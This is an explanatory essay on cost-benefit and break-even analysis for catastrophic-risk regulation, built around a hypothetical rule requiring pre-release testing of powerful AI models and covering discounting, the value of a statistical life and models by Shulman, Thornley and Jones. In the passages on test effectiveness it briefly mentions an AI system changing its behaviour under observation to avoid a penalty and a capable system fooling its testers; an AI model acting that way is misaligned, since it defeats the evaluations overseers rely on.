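# Cost-Benefit Analysis, Catastrophic Risk and Rights in Regulation

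## What a cost-benefit test asks and what a rights claim asks

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging a policy by comparing its expected gains and losses, in money as far as possible. Governments use it mostly on regulation. Before an agency issues a rule, its economists estimate the rule's costs and benefits, and the agency publishes the estimates in an impact assessment. The method works reasonably well for rules whose effects are frequent and well recorded. It works less well when the benefit is a lower chance of a rare disaster, and it offers no obvious way to account for the claim that somebody has a right.

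Rules on artificial intelligence raise both difficulties. Suppose an agency proposes that companies must test any very powerful AI model before release. The tests would check whether the model could help a user attack a power grid or build a biological weapon, and whether its developers can reliably correct it and shut it down. If the model fails, the company must fix it or hold it back. An economist will ask whether the rule's gains exceed its losses. Someone else may ask whether the rule, or its absence, wrongs anyone. Two people can agree on the first question and still disagree on the second.

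### From baseline to net benefit

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal rulemaking, sets out the usual steps of a cost-benefit analysis in *Circular No. A-4* (2023). The Trump administration withdrew this edition in 2025, but the sequence is standard. The analyst first explains why the market will not solve the problem on its own. With AI testing, the likely reason is an externality, a harm that falls on outsiders, because a company that releases a dangerous model pays for only part of the damage.

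The analyst next sets the baseline, a description of the world without the rule. Large AI developers already run some safety tests voluntarily. The analyst may not attribute to the rule the benefits or costs of tests that would have happened anyway, so voluntary testing reduces both the rule's estimated benefits and its estimated costs. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, also wants analysts to separate the effects of an agency's own decision from the effects of what Congress has already ordered.

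The analyst then compares alternatives, usually several versions of the rule that differ in strictness. Here are three versions of the testing rule, with invented figures in millions of dollars:

| Version | Cost | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs its own tests | 10 | 40 | 4.0 | 30 |
| An outside laboratory runs them | 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 50 |
| Outside tests plus a six-month wait | 120 | 130 | 1.1 | 10 |

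Self-testing has the best ratio of benefits to costs, but outside testing produces $20 million more in net benefits. OMB warned agencies against ranking options by ratio for this reason, and advised them to look at the added costs and benefits of each stricter option. Moving from self-testing to an outside laboratory costs $40 million more and brings $60 million more in benefits. Adding the wait costs another $70 million and brings only $30 million more in benefits.

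Each figure combines several effects. Testing takes staff and computing time, delays sales, and may delay a model that would have helped doctors. Robinson suggests counting the resources people put in as costs and the resulting changes in welfare as benefits, with any side effect placed in the same category as whatever it offsets. Delayed medical help would then reduce the benefits of testing rather than add to its costs. The choice of category does not change the net benefit, but it does change the benefit-cost ratio.

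Cost-benefit analysis does not count money that merely changes hands as a net cost or benefit. If a company pays a fine to the Treasury, its loss cancels the Treasury's gain. This convention can hide a policy's purpose entirely. Leiserson's *Reforming regulation* gives an example. In 2024, the US Treasury expected a set of measures against tax avoidance by large partnerships to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part of the package, its analysis treated any lost tax revenue as a transfer, so the only material effect it reported was a saving of $163 million in compliance costs.

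### Willingness to pay and the absent compensation

The remaining effects need prices. Wages can serve as the price of staff time. Safety has no market price, so economists use willingness to pay, which is the most that the people affected would give up to have the improvement. They estimate this from surveys or from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. To calculate the value of a statistical life, they take what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death and scale it up to one expected death avoided.

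Adding up these sums across a population requires another assumption. Some people gain from a rule and others lose, and the total alone is no reason for the losers to accept it. The standard answer, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. If the testing rule costs developers $50 million and the public values the added safety at $100 million, the public could repay the developers in full and still be $50 million better off. The rule passes the test even if the public never pays them.

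An unweighted cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar the same whoever receives it, as Cordes (2026) points out in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so rich people's preferences count for more. The 2023 guidance let agencies correct for this with weights. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), OMB recommended basing them on an elasticity of 1.4, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At 1.4, a dollar to someone with half the reference income counts about 2.6 times (2^1.4) as much as a dollar to someone at the reference income.

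Cordes, who reviewed the draft for OMB, doubted that evidence could support such weights. He also objected that they combine two separate findings, whether a rule is efficient and whether it is fair, into one number. He preferred that agencies show who gains and who loses and leave the weighing to politicians. That seems sounder for an official document, since readers can then see the judgment and dispute it. OMB partly followed this approach by still requiring agencies to publish the unweighted result.

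### Discounting

Costs and benefits arrive at different times, and economists count later ones for less because money today can earn a return and most people would rather have a good thing sooner. The analyst converts each future amount into a present value by dividing it by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the amount arrives. Net benefit is total discounted benefits minus total discounted costs.

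Suppose a testing rule costs $40 million now and prevents $100 million of damage 30 years from now. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the benefit has a present value of $55 million, and the rule passes. At 3 percent, it is worth $41 million, and the rule barely passes. At 7 percent, it is worth $13 million, and the rule fails badly, even though the estimates of what the rule will do are the same in all three cases.

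Cordes traces the default discount rate in American guidance from 10 percent to 7 percent in 1992. OMB kept that rate in 2003, alongside a lower rate of 3 percent. Its 2023 draft lowered the default to 1.7 percent, which the final version rounded up to 2 percent. Cordes thought 1.7 percent was falsely precise. He also thought it was probably too low, because monetary policy had held interest rates down for some of the years it was based on. He would have preferred about 3 percent, with 2 percent as the low value and 4 or 5 percent as the high value.

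These American rates come from markets. The British government instead builds its rate up from assumptions about growth and fairness between generations, using a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here δ is a pure preference for the present, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and η is the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Britain sets δ at 1.5 percent, *g* at 2 percent and η at 1, which gives a discount rate of 3.5 percent. Someone who thinks it is wrong to favour the present for its own sake will set δ near zero and get a much lower rate. The formula makes this ethical disagreement explicit but does not settle it.

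When the correct discount rate is uncertain, the effective rate falls as benefits move further into the future. If the true rate is equally likely to be 2 or 7 percent, the average of the two present values matches a single rate of about 3.6 percent over 30 years and about 2.7 percent over 100 years. The rate falls because distant benefits have so little present value at 7 percent that the average comes almost entirely from the 2 percent case. Some economists therefore recommend rates that decline with time for policies that affect later generations. Cordes accepts that the literature gives this some support, but warns that the exact schedule depends heavily on which rates the analyst thinks possible.

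### Effects without a price and outcomes without a probability

An analyst monetizes an effect by giving it a money value, and quantifies it by counting it in any unit. If neither is possible, the analyst describes the effect in words. In the assessment of the testing rule, engineers' hours would appear in dollars, the number of postponed releases might appear as a count, and a loss of public trust after an accident would probably be described in a paragraph.

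In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on pollution from gas turbines that has effects at all three levels. The agency estimated the costs to business in dollars. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that EPA would still count the cuts in emissions, but it stopped putting money values on the health benefits, which it said had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) reports that the rule therefore describes the health effects only in words. EPA had put money values on such benefits for about 30 years, and its scientific advisers had supported how it handled the uncertainty.

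In its 2023 guidance, OMB said that a monetary total does not adequately summarize a rule if it leaves out important effects. In that case, the option with the highest monetized net benefit may not be the best. OMB asked analysts to judge whether the missing effects could change the ranking of the options, and to show their reasoning.

A missing probability is a different problem from a missing price. To handle risk, analysts multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results to get an expected value. If a $10 billion accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and testing would prevent it, testing is worth $10 million a year. This works for car crashes, where insurers have long records. Under deep uncertainty, there are no probabilities, or none that informed people agree on. One expert may put the yearly chance of a $10 billion AI accident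 at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, which makes the same test worth either $100 million or $10,000 a year. Counting engineers' hours more carefully would not resolve that disagreement.

### Who requires the analysis

In the United States, the duty to weigh costs against benefits comes mainly from presidential orders. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered agencies not to regulate unless the potential benefits to society "outweigh" the potential costs (McCabe 2026, *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*). Bill Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. It requires an agency to make "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". The agency must also consider effects that are hard to quantify, and it should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits, including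 fairness and the distribution of gains.

Clinton's change from "outweigh" to "justify" matters for a rule against catastrophe, though Fraas and colleagues think he preserved the essence of Reagan's test. An agency can reasonably conclude that a benefit without a price justifies a cost, even when it could hardly prove that the benefit outweighs the cost in dollars.

Both orders apply only as far as the law permits, and Congress can tell an agency to decide on other grounds, as it did in much of the Clean Air Act. Agencies must do the full analysis for "economically significant" rules. These include any rule with a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more, according to *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the branch of OMB that reviews draft rules. Since February 2025, OIRA has also reviewed rules from agencies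 that were historically independent of the president, as OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out.

Circular A-4 is OMB's manual for the analysis. OMB issued it in 2003 and did not revise it until November 2023, when it added the lower discount rate, the optional weights and more room for effects on people abroad. The revision took effect for proposed rules in March 2024 and for most final rules on 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025 President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. Cordes wrote in February 2026 that the 2003 Circular "remains as the guiding document", and OMB does not appear to have issued a successor since. Leiserson still treated the White House requirement as current in October 2026, and he and Kathleen Bryant did the same in a piece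 that Speck (2026) excerpted in November in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

The manual is back, but agencies must also follow Trump's order of 31 January 2025. It requires them to name at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with the savings. Fraas and colleagues argue that the order effectively has agencies compare costs with cost savings instead of with benefits. On that reading, the agency behind the AI testing rule could show an enormous gain in safety and still have to name ten rules for repeal. It might avoid this requirement by presenting the rule as a matter of national security, which the order exempts.

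The European Commission prepares impact assessments for proposals likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects, and California requires its agencies to write standardized assessments for major regulations. Legislatures usually don't have to do this, so a testing requirement may need a full analysis if an agency adopts it but none if a legislature does.

### What a rights claim asks

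People who argue from rights hold that we must do something, or must not do it, because of what we owe to a person, whatever the total costs and benefits. Such arguments can support or oppose the testing rule. People whom a dangerous model could harm never agreed to that risk, and they may claim that the state owes them protection. A company, or a researcher who wants to publish a model, may claim freedom from regulation, arguing that the state has no right to demand tests before people may speak or trade.

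In an October 2025 memo, the White House budget office (OMB) encouraged agencies to analyse costs and benefits where they can, but let them use unquantified considerations such as private liberty and market freedom to help justify repealing a rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation* (2025). Stawasz, in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis*, disputes that deregulation has special benefits of this kind. Even on OMB's terms, liberty is one more benefit, which a large enough cost could outweigh. A person who claims a right denies that the relative size of costs and benefits settles the matter.

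Economists and people who claim a right disagree most over compensation. Economists consider it enough that the winners could compensate the losers, while people who claim a right care whether the losers were actually compensated and whether they consented beforehand. If an untested model caused a disaster in a town, the residents would find little comfort in the fact that the model's users gained more than the town lost.

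Rights also affect how the analyst measures benefits. Suppose that each of a million households would pay at most $50 for the protection that testing gives, but would demand $200 to go without it. Economists call the larger sum willingness to accept. The benefit of the rule is $50 million if the households have no right to safety and must buy it, but $200 million if they have that right and the company must buy it from them. A rule that costs $100 million therefore passes only if the households have the right, so the analyst must decide who is entitled to what before choosing which sum to use.

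## Pricing a catastrophe, and finding the probability that would justify a rule

The main benefit of an AI testing rule would be the deaths it prevents. To compare that benefit with the rule's cost, an analyst needs a monetary value for preventing a death, which economists have spent decades estimating. The analyst also needs the probability of the disaster, and for AI nobody has a reliable figure. Without one, the analyst can use break-even analysis to calculate how likely the disaster would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its cost. Readers then judge whether the disaster is at least that likely.

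### The value of a statistical life

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from how people trade money against small risks, not from what someone would take in exchange for certain death. Imagine two jobs that are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,300 more. Together, 10,000 workers in the riskier job earn an extra $13 million a year, and on average one more of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million. Real jobs also differ in skill, comfort and location, so economists have to estimate how much of a pay gap comes from the danger alone.

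Safety purchases provide similar evidence. Someone who pays $65 for a smoke alarm that cuts their risk of death by 1 in 200,000 values a statistical life at $13 million or more, since they might have paid a higher price. Someone who knows the same facts and leaves the alarm on the shelf values it at less. American agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European agencies tend to rely on surveys that ask people what they would pay, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

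The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department has kept the same method since 2013 and adjusts the result for inflation and growth in real incomes. Other agencies use similar figures. For 2021, the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, while the health department and the EPA each used about $12 million. These differences are much smaller than the margin of error, which the Department of Transportation gave as a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million for that year.

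The newsletter Platypus Economics applies the method to airbags. Airbags cost Americans an estimated $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, which is about $1.2 million per life saved. At $10 million per statistical life, the benefit is $50 billion, roughly eight times the cost. AI disasters have no equivalent of crash records, so an analyst has to estimate the benefit of a testing rule from separate assumptions.

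### The break-even probability

A first estimate needs four numbers:

Annual benefit = *r* × *p* × *N* × *V*

Here *p* is the yearly probability of the disaster, *r* is the share of that probability that the rule removes (not the discount rate), *N* is the number of deaths if the disaster happens, and *V* is the value of a statistical life. If a disaster that would kill 1 million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A rule that removes a tenth of that probability saves an average of 100 lives a year, worth $1.3 billion at $13 million each.

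To find the break-even probability, p*, the analyst sets the benefit equal to the rule's annual cost, *C*, and solves for the probability:

p* = *C* / (*r* × *N* × *V*)

Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and removes 10 percent of the probability of a disaster that would kill 1 million people. If *V* is $13 million, slightly below the Department of Transportation's figure for 2023, p* is $500 million divided by $1.3 trillion, or about 1 in 2,600 a year. The rule's benefits cover its costs if the disaster is at least that likely. With the department's current figure of $14.2 million, p* would be about 1 in 2,800, so updating *V* changes the threshold little.

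If the disaster would kill 50 people, the formula gives a p* of 7.7, which is above 1, so no probability could justify the rule. Even if the disaster were certain to strike every year, the rule would save only five lives a year, worth $65 million. It would have to save about 38 lives a year on average to cover its cost.

The table gives the break-even probability for the same $500 million rule at other death tolls and other levels of effectiveness:

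| Deaths if the disaster happens | *r* = 20% | *r* = 10% | *r* = 5% | *r* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | none | none | none |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5.2 | 1 in 2.6 | 1 in 1.3 | none |
| 100,000 | 1 in 520 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 26 |
| 1 million | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 260 |

Halving *r* doubles p*. If the tests remove 5 percent of the danger instead of 10 percent, a disaster that kills 1 million people must have a yearly chance of at least 1 in 1,300 for the rule's benefits to cover its costs.

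Analysts usually know as little about *r* as about *p*. For a testing rule, *r* is a product of several guesses. Perhaps half the danger comes from models that the rule covers, the tests catch 40 percent of the dangerous ones, and developers manage to repair half of those. Then *r* is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. None of these guesses rests on a track record. The second is especially doubtful, because a system may act differently when someone is testing it. Shulman and Thornley mention a recorded case in which a system changed its behaviour under observation to avoid a penalty.

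An analyst can combine the two unknowns into *r* × *p*, the amount by which the rule lowers the yearly probability. For 1 million deaths, the rule breaks even if that amount is 1 in 26,000. But averaging *r* and *p* separately and then multiplying them would be a mistake, because tests may work worst where AI is most dangerous. For example, two views might be equally credible. On the first, the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and tests remove only 2 percent of it, because a system capable of causing one can also fool its testers. On the second, the chance is 1 in 100,000 and tests remove 18 percent of it. The average *r* is 10 percent and the average *p* is about 1 in 2,000, which gives a yearly benefit of about $660 million, so the rule passes. If the analyst instead calculates the benefit on each view and averages the results, the figure is about $140 million, and the rule fails.

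### Shulman and Thornley on catastrophe spending

Shulman and Thornley fill in all the numbers and conclude that the US government spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Since no such event has happened, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10 percent for AI, 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 percent for engineered pandemics. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is about 17 percent over the century, or 1.85 percent a decade if spread evenly. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five-ninths of that, or about 1 percent over the decade, which they put at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

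They then list measures that the government could fund, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They project a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years, of which AI work might take up to $10 billion. They expect the whole package to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The benefit follows in four steps:

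1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which is five-ninths of 0.1, rounded down.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 percent for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The package's benefits therefore exceed its costs by about $246 billion, even if all the costs come at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

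The margin depends on how one prices a life. Health economists often price a quality-adjusted life-year, meaning a year of life in good health. Shulman and Thornley report that at $100,000 per year, the benefit of the 0.1-point cut falls to $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers often cite, the benefit would be half that. The package as a whole would then fail a cost-benefit test, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still pass. They also argue that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s.

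Many people who want more spending of this kind are longtermists, who are particularly concerned with the distant future. A prominent longtermist argument is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument requires too much of a democracy. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad morally, people today should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in the risk of extinction. A government might have to cut Social Security and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization, and voters would reject this.

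The calculation counts only American lives. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, and that share alone is worth $517 billion, still more than the package costs. So a reader can accept the conclusion without giving any weight to future generations.

The 0.1-point cut is harder to defend. Shulman and Thornley claim that if we imagine a very large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than they give. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. That is about 3 percent of the risk if Ord's estimates are right, but a third of it if the true risk is ten times lower.

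One argument for the pandemic measures doesn't rely on forecasts of unprecedented events. One estimate puts the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. This argument doesn't work for AI, because there has been no AI disaster on that scale from which to estimate a frequency.

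### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The growth economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only AI and assumes that companies will develop it whatever happens. He begins with the same arithmetic. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual American GDP per person, about $85,000. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, though he grants that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

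In his model, a representative person divides each year's income between consumption and risk reduction for *T* years. At the end of that period AI either kills everyone or does not. The probability of extinction depends on spending, *x*:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

The risk with no spending is δ₀. The share that money can remove is φ, and α governs how quickly spending removes it. The first dollars lower the risk fastest, and the risk never falls below (1 − φ)δ₀. The person keeps spending until one more dollar spent on safety is worth no more than one more dollar of consumption.

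For the baseline, Jones sets δ₀ at 1 percent, φ at one half and *T* at 10 years. He assumes that a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. A remaining life is worth 180 years of average consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000), and future generations count for nothing. On these assumptions the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which reduces the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

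| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Extinction risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Value of a statistical life is $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 |
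| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

The best safety budget falls when spending is less effective, because safety is then poor value for money, but it also falls when spending is much more effective, because a smaller sum then removes most of the risk.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The extinction risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 percent. On average, the best budget was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he raised the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 percent.

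Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Jones gives an approximate condition for this:

ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and *W* is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP per person. In the baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is well worth it. If the extinction risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the left side would be 0.3, and the best budget would be zero. With everything else at the baseline, the break-even probability in Jones's model is about a third of a percent.

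The 65 percent from his random runs depends on the ranges Jones chose for his assumptions. The weakest input is ξ, which he varies from 0 to 99 percent because there is no evidence about how much spending a year's GDP would reduce AI risk. Still, the sums are large. Shulman and Thornley's package against three kinds of catastrophe would cost about $40 billion a year, or roughly 0.14 percent of American GDP. Even a tenth of Jones's average would be several times that amount, spent on AI alone.

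### Accepting risk in exchange for growth

Jones had earlier asked whether people should accept a dangerous technology at all. As he summarizes his 2016 paper, life becomes more valuable as people grow richer, so it may be best to slow or even stop a technology that could kill them. In a 2024 paper, he supposed that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone, and he asked how much risk people should accept. Platypus Economics illustrates the tradeoff with a 1 percent risk every year instead. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer than today if they survived, but there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone had died. Platypus Economics also notes that Jones wrote his papers before starting his current leave from Stanford to work at the AI company Anthropic.

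Whether that is a good bet depends on how much extra wealth improves the lives of people who are already rich. Under log utility, a standard assumption in economics, each 10 percent rise in income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich they are. According to the newsletter, the bet is worth taking under that assumption. Other economists, including Jones in his 2025 model, assume that each further 10 percent rise adds less and that well-being approaches a ceiling.

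A rough calculation with Jones's figures shows the difference. If 40 remaining years of life are worth 180 years of consumption, one year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption, or 4.5 units of well-being. Under log utility, becoming 45 times richer adds the natural logarithm of 45, about 3.8 units, for a total of 8.3. A person offered those riches at once should accept up to a 46 percent chance of death to get them, because a 54 percent chance of 8.3 units is worth 4.5. On the curve in the 2025 model, no amount of wealth can add more than one unit, so the largest acceptable risk is about 18 percent. A one-in-three chance of extinction is therefore acceptable under log utility but not under the other curve, even though the facts about AI are the same.

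Jones found that if AI also lowers ordinary mortality through better medicine, relatively large risks can be worth taking. This holds even if the value of wealth has a ceiling, because people would be risking their lives for longer lives as well as more goods.

### Where the formula fits badly

Economists derive *V* from choices about small risks, but it often still applies to a disaster that threatens everyone, because what matters is how much the rule changes each person's risk. At its break-even point, with 1 million American deaths at stake, the $500 million rule costs each American about $1.50 a year and lowers each one's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 8.6 million. People make trades of that size when they buy smoke alarms.

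The price is less reliable when the change in risk is large. Nobody can pay $100,000 out of a year's income of $85,000, though people can spread the payment over many years. Each additional dollar given up also hurts more than the last. A simple approximation in Jones's paper ignores this and understates how fast the returns to safety spending fall. It puts the best safety budget at 40 percent of GDP, while his full model, which accounts for both, gives 15.8 percent.

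*V* may also be too low. A worker who takes a dangerous job assumes that his family and his town will carry on if he dies, so his wages don't measure what he would pay to prevent the deaths of everyone he knows. The formula treats a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death a year, but many people would find the first much worse. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher value for deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. They point out that the EPA and the British Treasury have each recommended a higher value for cancer risks than for accidents, because cancer is a more unpleasant way to die.

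The formula also leaves out everything except deaths. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) provides for comparable values for injuries, and an analyst can add these to property damage and lost output in a single sum, *L*:

p* = *C* / (*r* × (*N* × *V* + *L*))

Such losses can be as large as the monetary value of the deaths. The $16 trillion estimate for Covid-19 used a projection of 625,000 American deaths, which even at $13 million each would account for only about $8 trillion. For smaller disasters, the extra losses may not be enough to justify a rule. With 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, either of which some AI statutes treat as catastrophic, the $500 million rule would bring at most $165 million a year in benefits.

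A rule that delays AI also deprives people of its benefits. Suppose that the testing rule holds up medical tools, and that 500 people die each year who would otherwise have lived. At $13 million each, the annual loss is $6.5 billion, 13 times the rule's monetary cost. Including this loss raises the break-even probability for a disaster with 1 million deaths from 1 in 2,600 to about 1 in 190. An analyst who prices the disaster but ignores the delay will therefore approve rules that cause more deaths than they prevent. It is just as easy to overestimate the loss from delay, since the tools may turn out to be worth little, or testing may not delay them.

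Economists disagree about delay even in theory. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if its harms are irreversible. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth may be best, because humanity would pass more quickly through the years in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend enough on safety.

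### Break-even analysis in American rulemaking

The White House manual, Circular A-4, calls the method threshold analysis. In the revoked 2023 edition, OMB told agencies to consider it when they could not put a dollar value on important effects, so that decision makers could see how much those effects might matter. The reinstated 2003 edition similarly tells analysts to ask how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero.

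Without such a figure, readers may take a missing price to mean zero. When the EPA stopped pricing the health benefits of its gas turbine rule, a *New York Times* headline said the agency now valued human life at "Zero Dollars", according to Mondaq. The agency could have calculated how many deaths the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost, and let readers compare that number with the medical evidence.

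Break-even analysis suits terrorism because attackers choose their targets and nobody can count the attacks that a security measure prevented. When the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed its Large Aircraft Security Program, it lacked the data to calculate either the risk of an attack or what people would pay to reduce it. To work around the missing *p*, it ran break-even analyses for four attack scenarios. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, gave the agency four points out of five for its treatment of uncertainty but zero for evidence that the measures would work, which it needed for *r*, because TSA described earlier aircraft rules without showing that they had achieved anything.

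Separate scenarios can also mislead. An agency may present the deadliest one, which gives the lowest break-even probability. Readers may also check each scenario alone and reject a worthwhile rule, since one rule can reduce several dangers at once. The $500 million rule breaks even at 1 in 260 for a disaster with 100,000 deaths and at 1 in 2,600 for one with 1 million deaths. If the true chances are 1 in 400 and 1 in 4,000, the rule fails both checks. But its expected benefits are $325 million a year for each scenario, and the $650 million total exceeds its cost.

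The most serious objection to break-even analysis is that someone still has to judge *p*. Sometimes this is easy, since no view about AI could justify the $500 million rule if the worst outcome were 50 deaths. But if the worst outcome were 1 million deaths, an official would have to decide whether the yearly chance is above or below 1 in 2,600. Few people have any feel for the difference between 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 26,000, so an official who already favours the rule can call either number plausible.

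Published estimates are of limited help. Ord's estimate of 10 percent per century for AI is about 1 in 950 a year, well above the break-even point, and it refers to a far worse disaster than 1 million deaths. But Shulman and Thornley, who rely on it, call the AI figures the most speculative of their estimates. They also mention that in an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, small changes in the framing of the questions had an implausibly large effect on the answers.

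## When the probability cannot be estimated

An official who uses break-even analysis still has to decide whether the disaster is more likely than the threshold. For the $500 million testing rule and a disaster that would kill 1 million people, the threshold was 1 in 2,600 a year. Economists have argued since the 1920s over whether anyone can sensibly assign a number to such a probability.

### Does every choice imply a probability?

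In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. John Maynard Keynes gave examples of uncertainty in 1937, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. He thought there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability of such things. More recently, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King have extended this view to pandemics, nuclear war and "our subjection to robots", and concluded that we can only tell stories about them.

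Kay and King also describe a worse condition, radical uncertainty, in which people cannot even list everything that might go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues believe AI is in this condition (*Dark Speculation*, 2025). A drug regulator who worries about liver damage knows what it looks like and only needs to find out how often the drug causes it, but nobody has a complete list of the harms AI could cause.

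Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, argues that deep uncertainty makes no sense as a guide to policy. He starts from Milton Friedman's reply to Knight that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, even if they refuse to name one. A commuter may insist that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but if she takes the subway anyway, she must think the chance is tiny.

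The Dutch book argument is meant to prove that refusing to assign probabilities is irrational. Suppose an official will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if an AI disaster happens next year, and will also pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. Whoever sells her both tickets collects $120 and pays out $100, whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. To avoid one, the official must set two prices that add up to $100, and her prices for other bets must meet similar conditions. Prices that meet these conditions follow the rules of probability, so a price of $5 for the disaster ticket amounts to a probability of 5 percent.

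The argument's weak point is its assumption that she will take one side of any bet. She might buy the disaster ticket for 10 cents or less, sell it for $10 or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, and we learn only that she won't commit to a single probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

Phillips-Robins accepts that many people find the assumption far-fetched. He answers that an official can decline a bet but can't decline to have a policy, since doing nothing about AI is also a choice and society will suffer if it is the wrong one. This is true, but it isn't enough for his argument, because the official's choice doesn't reveal an actual probability. An official who cares only about cost and benefit acts as if the yearly chance of disaster is above 1 in 2,600 if she adopts the $500 million rule, and below that if she rejects it.

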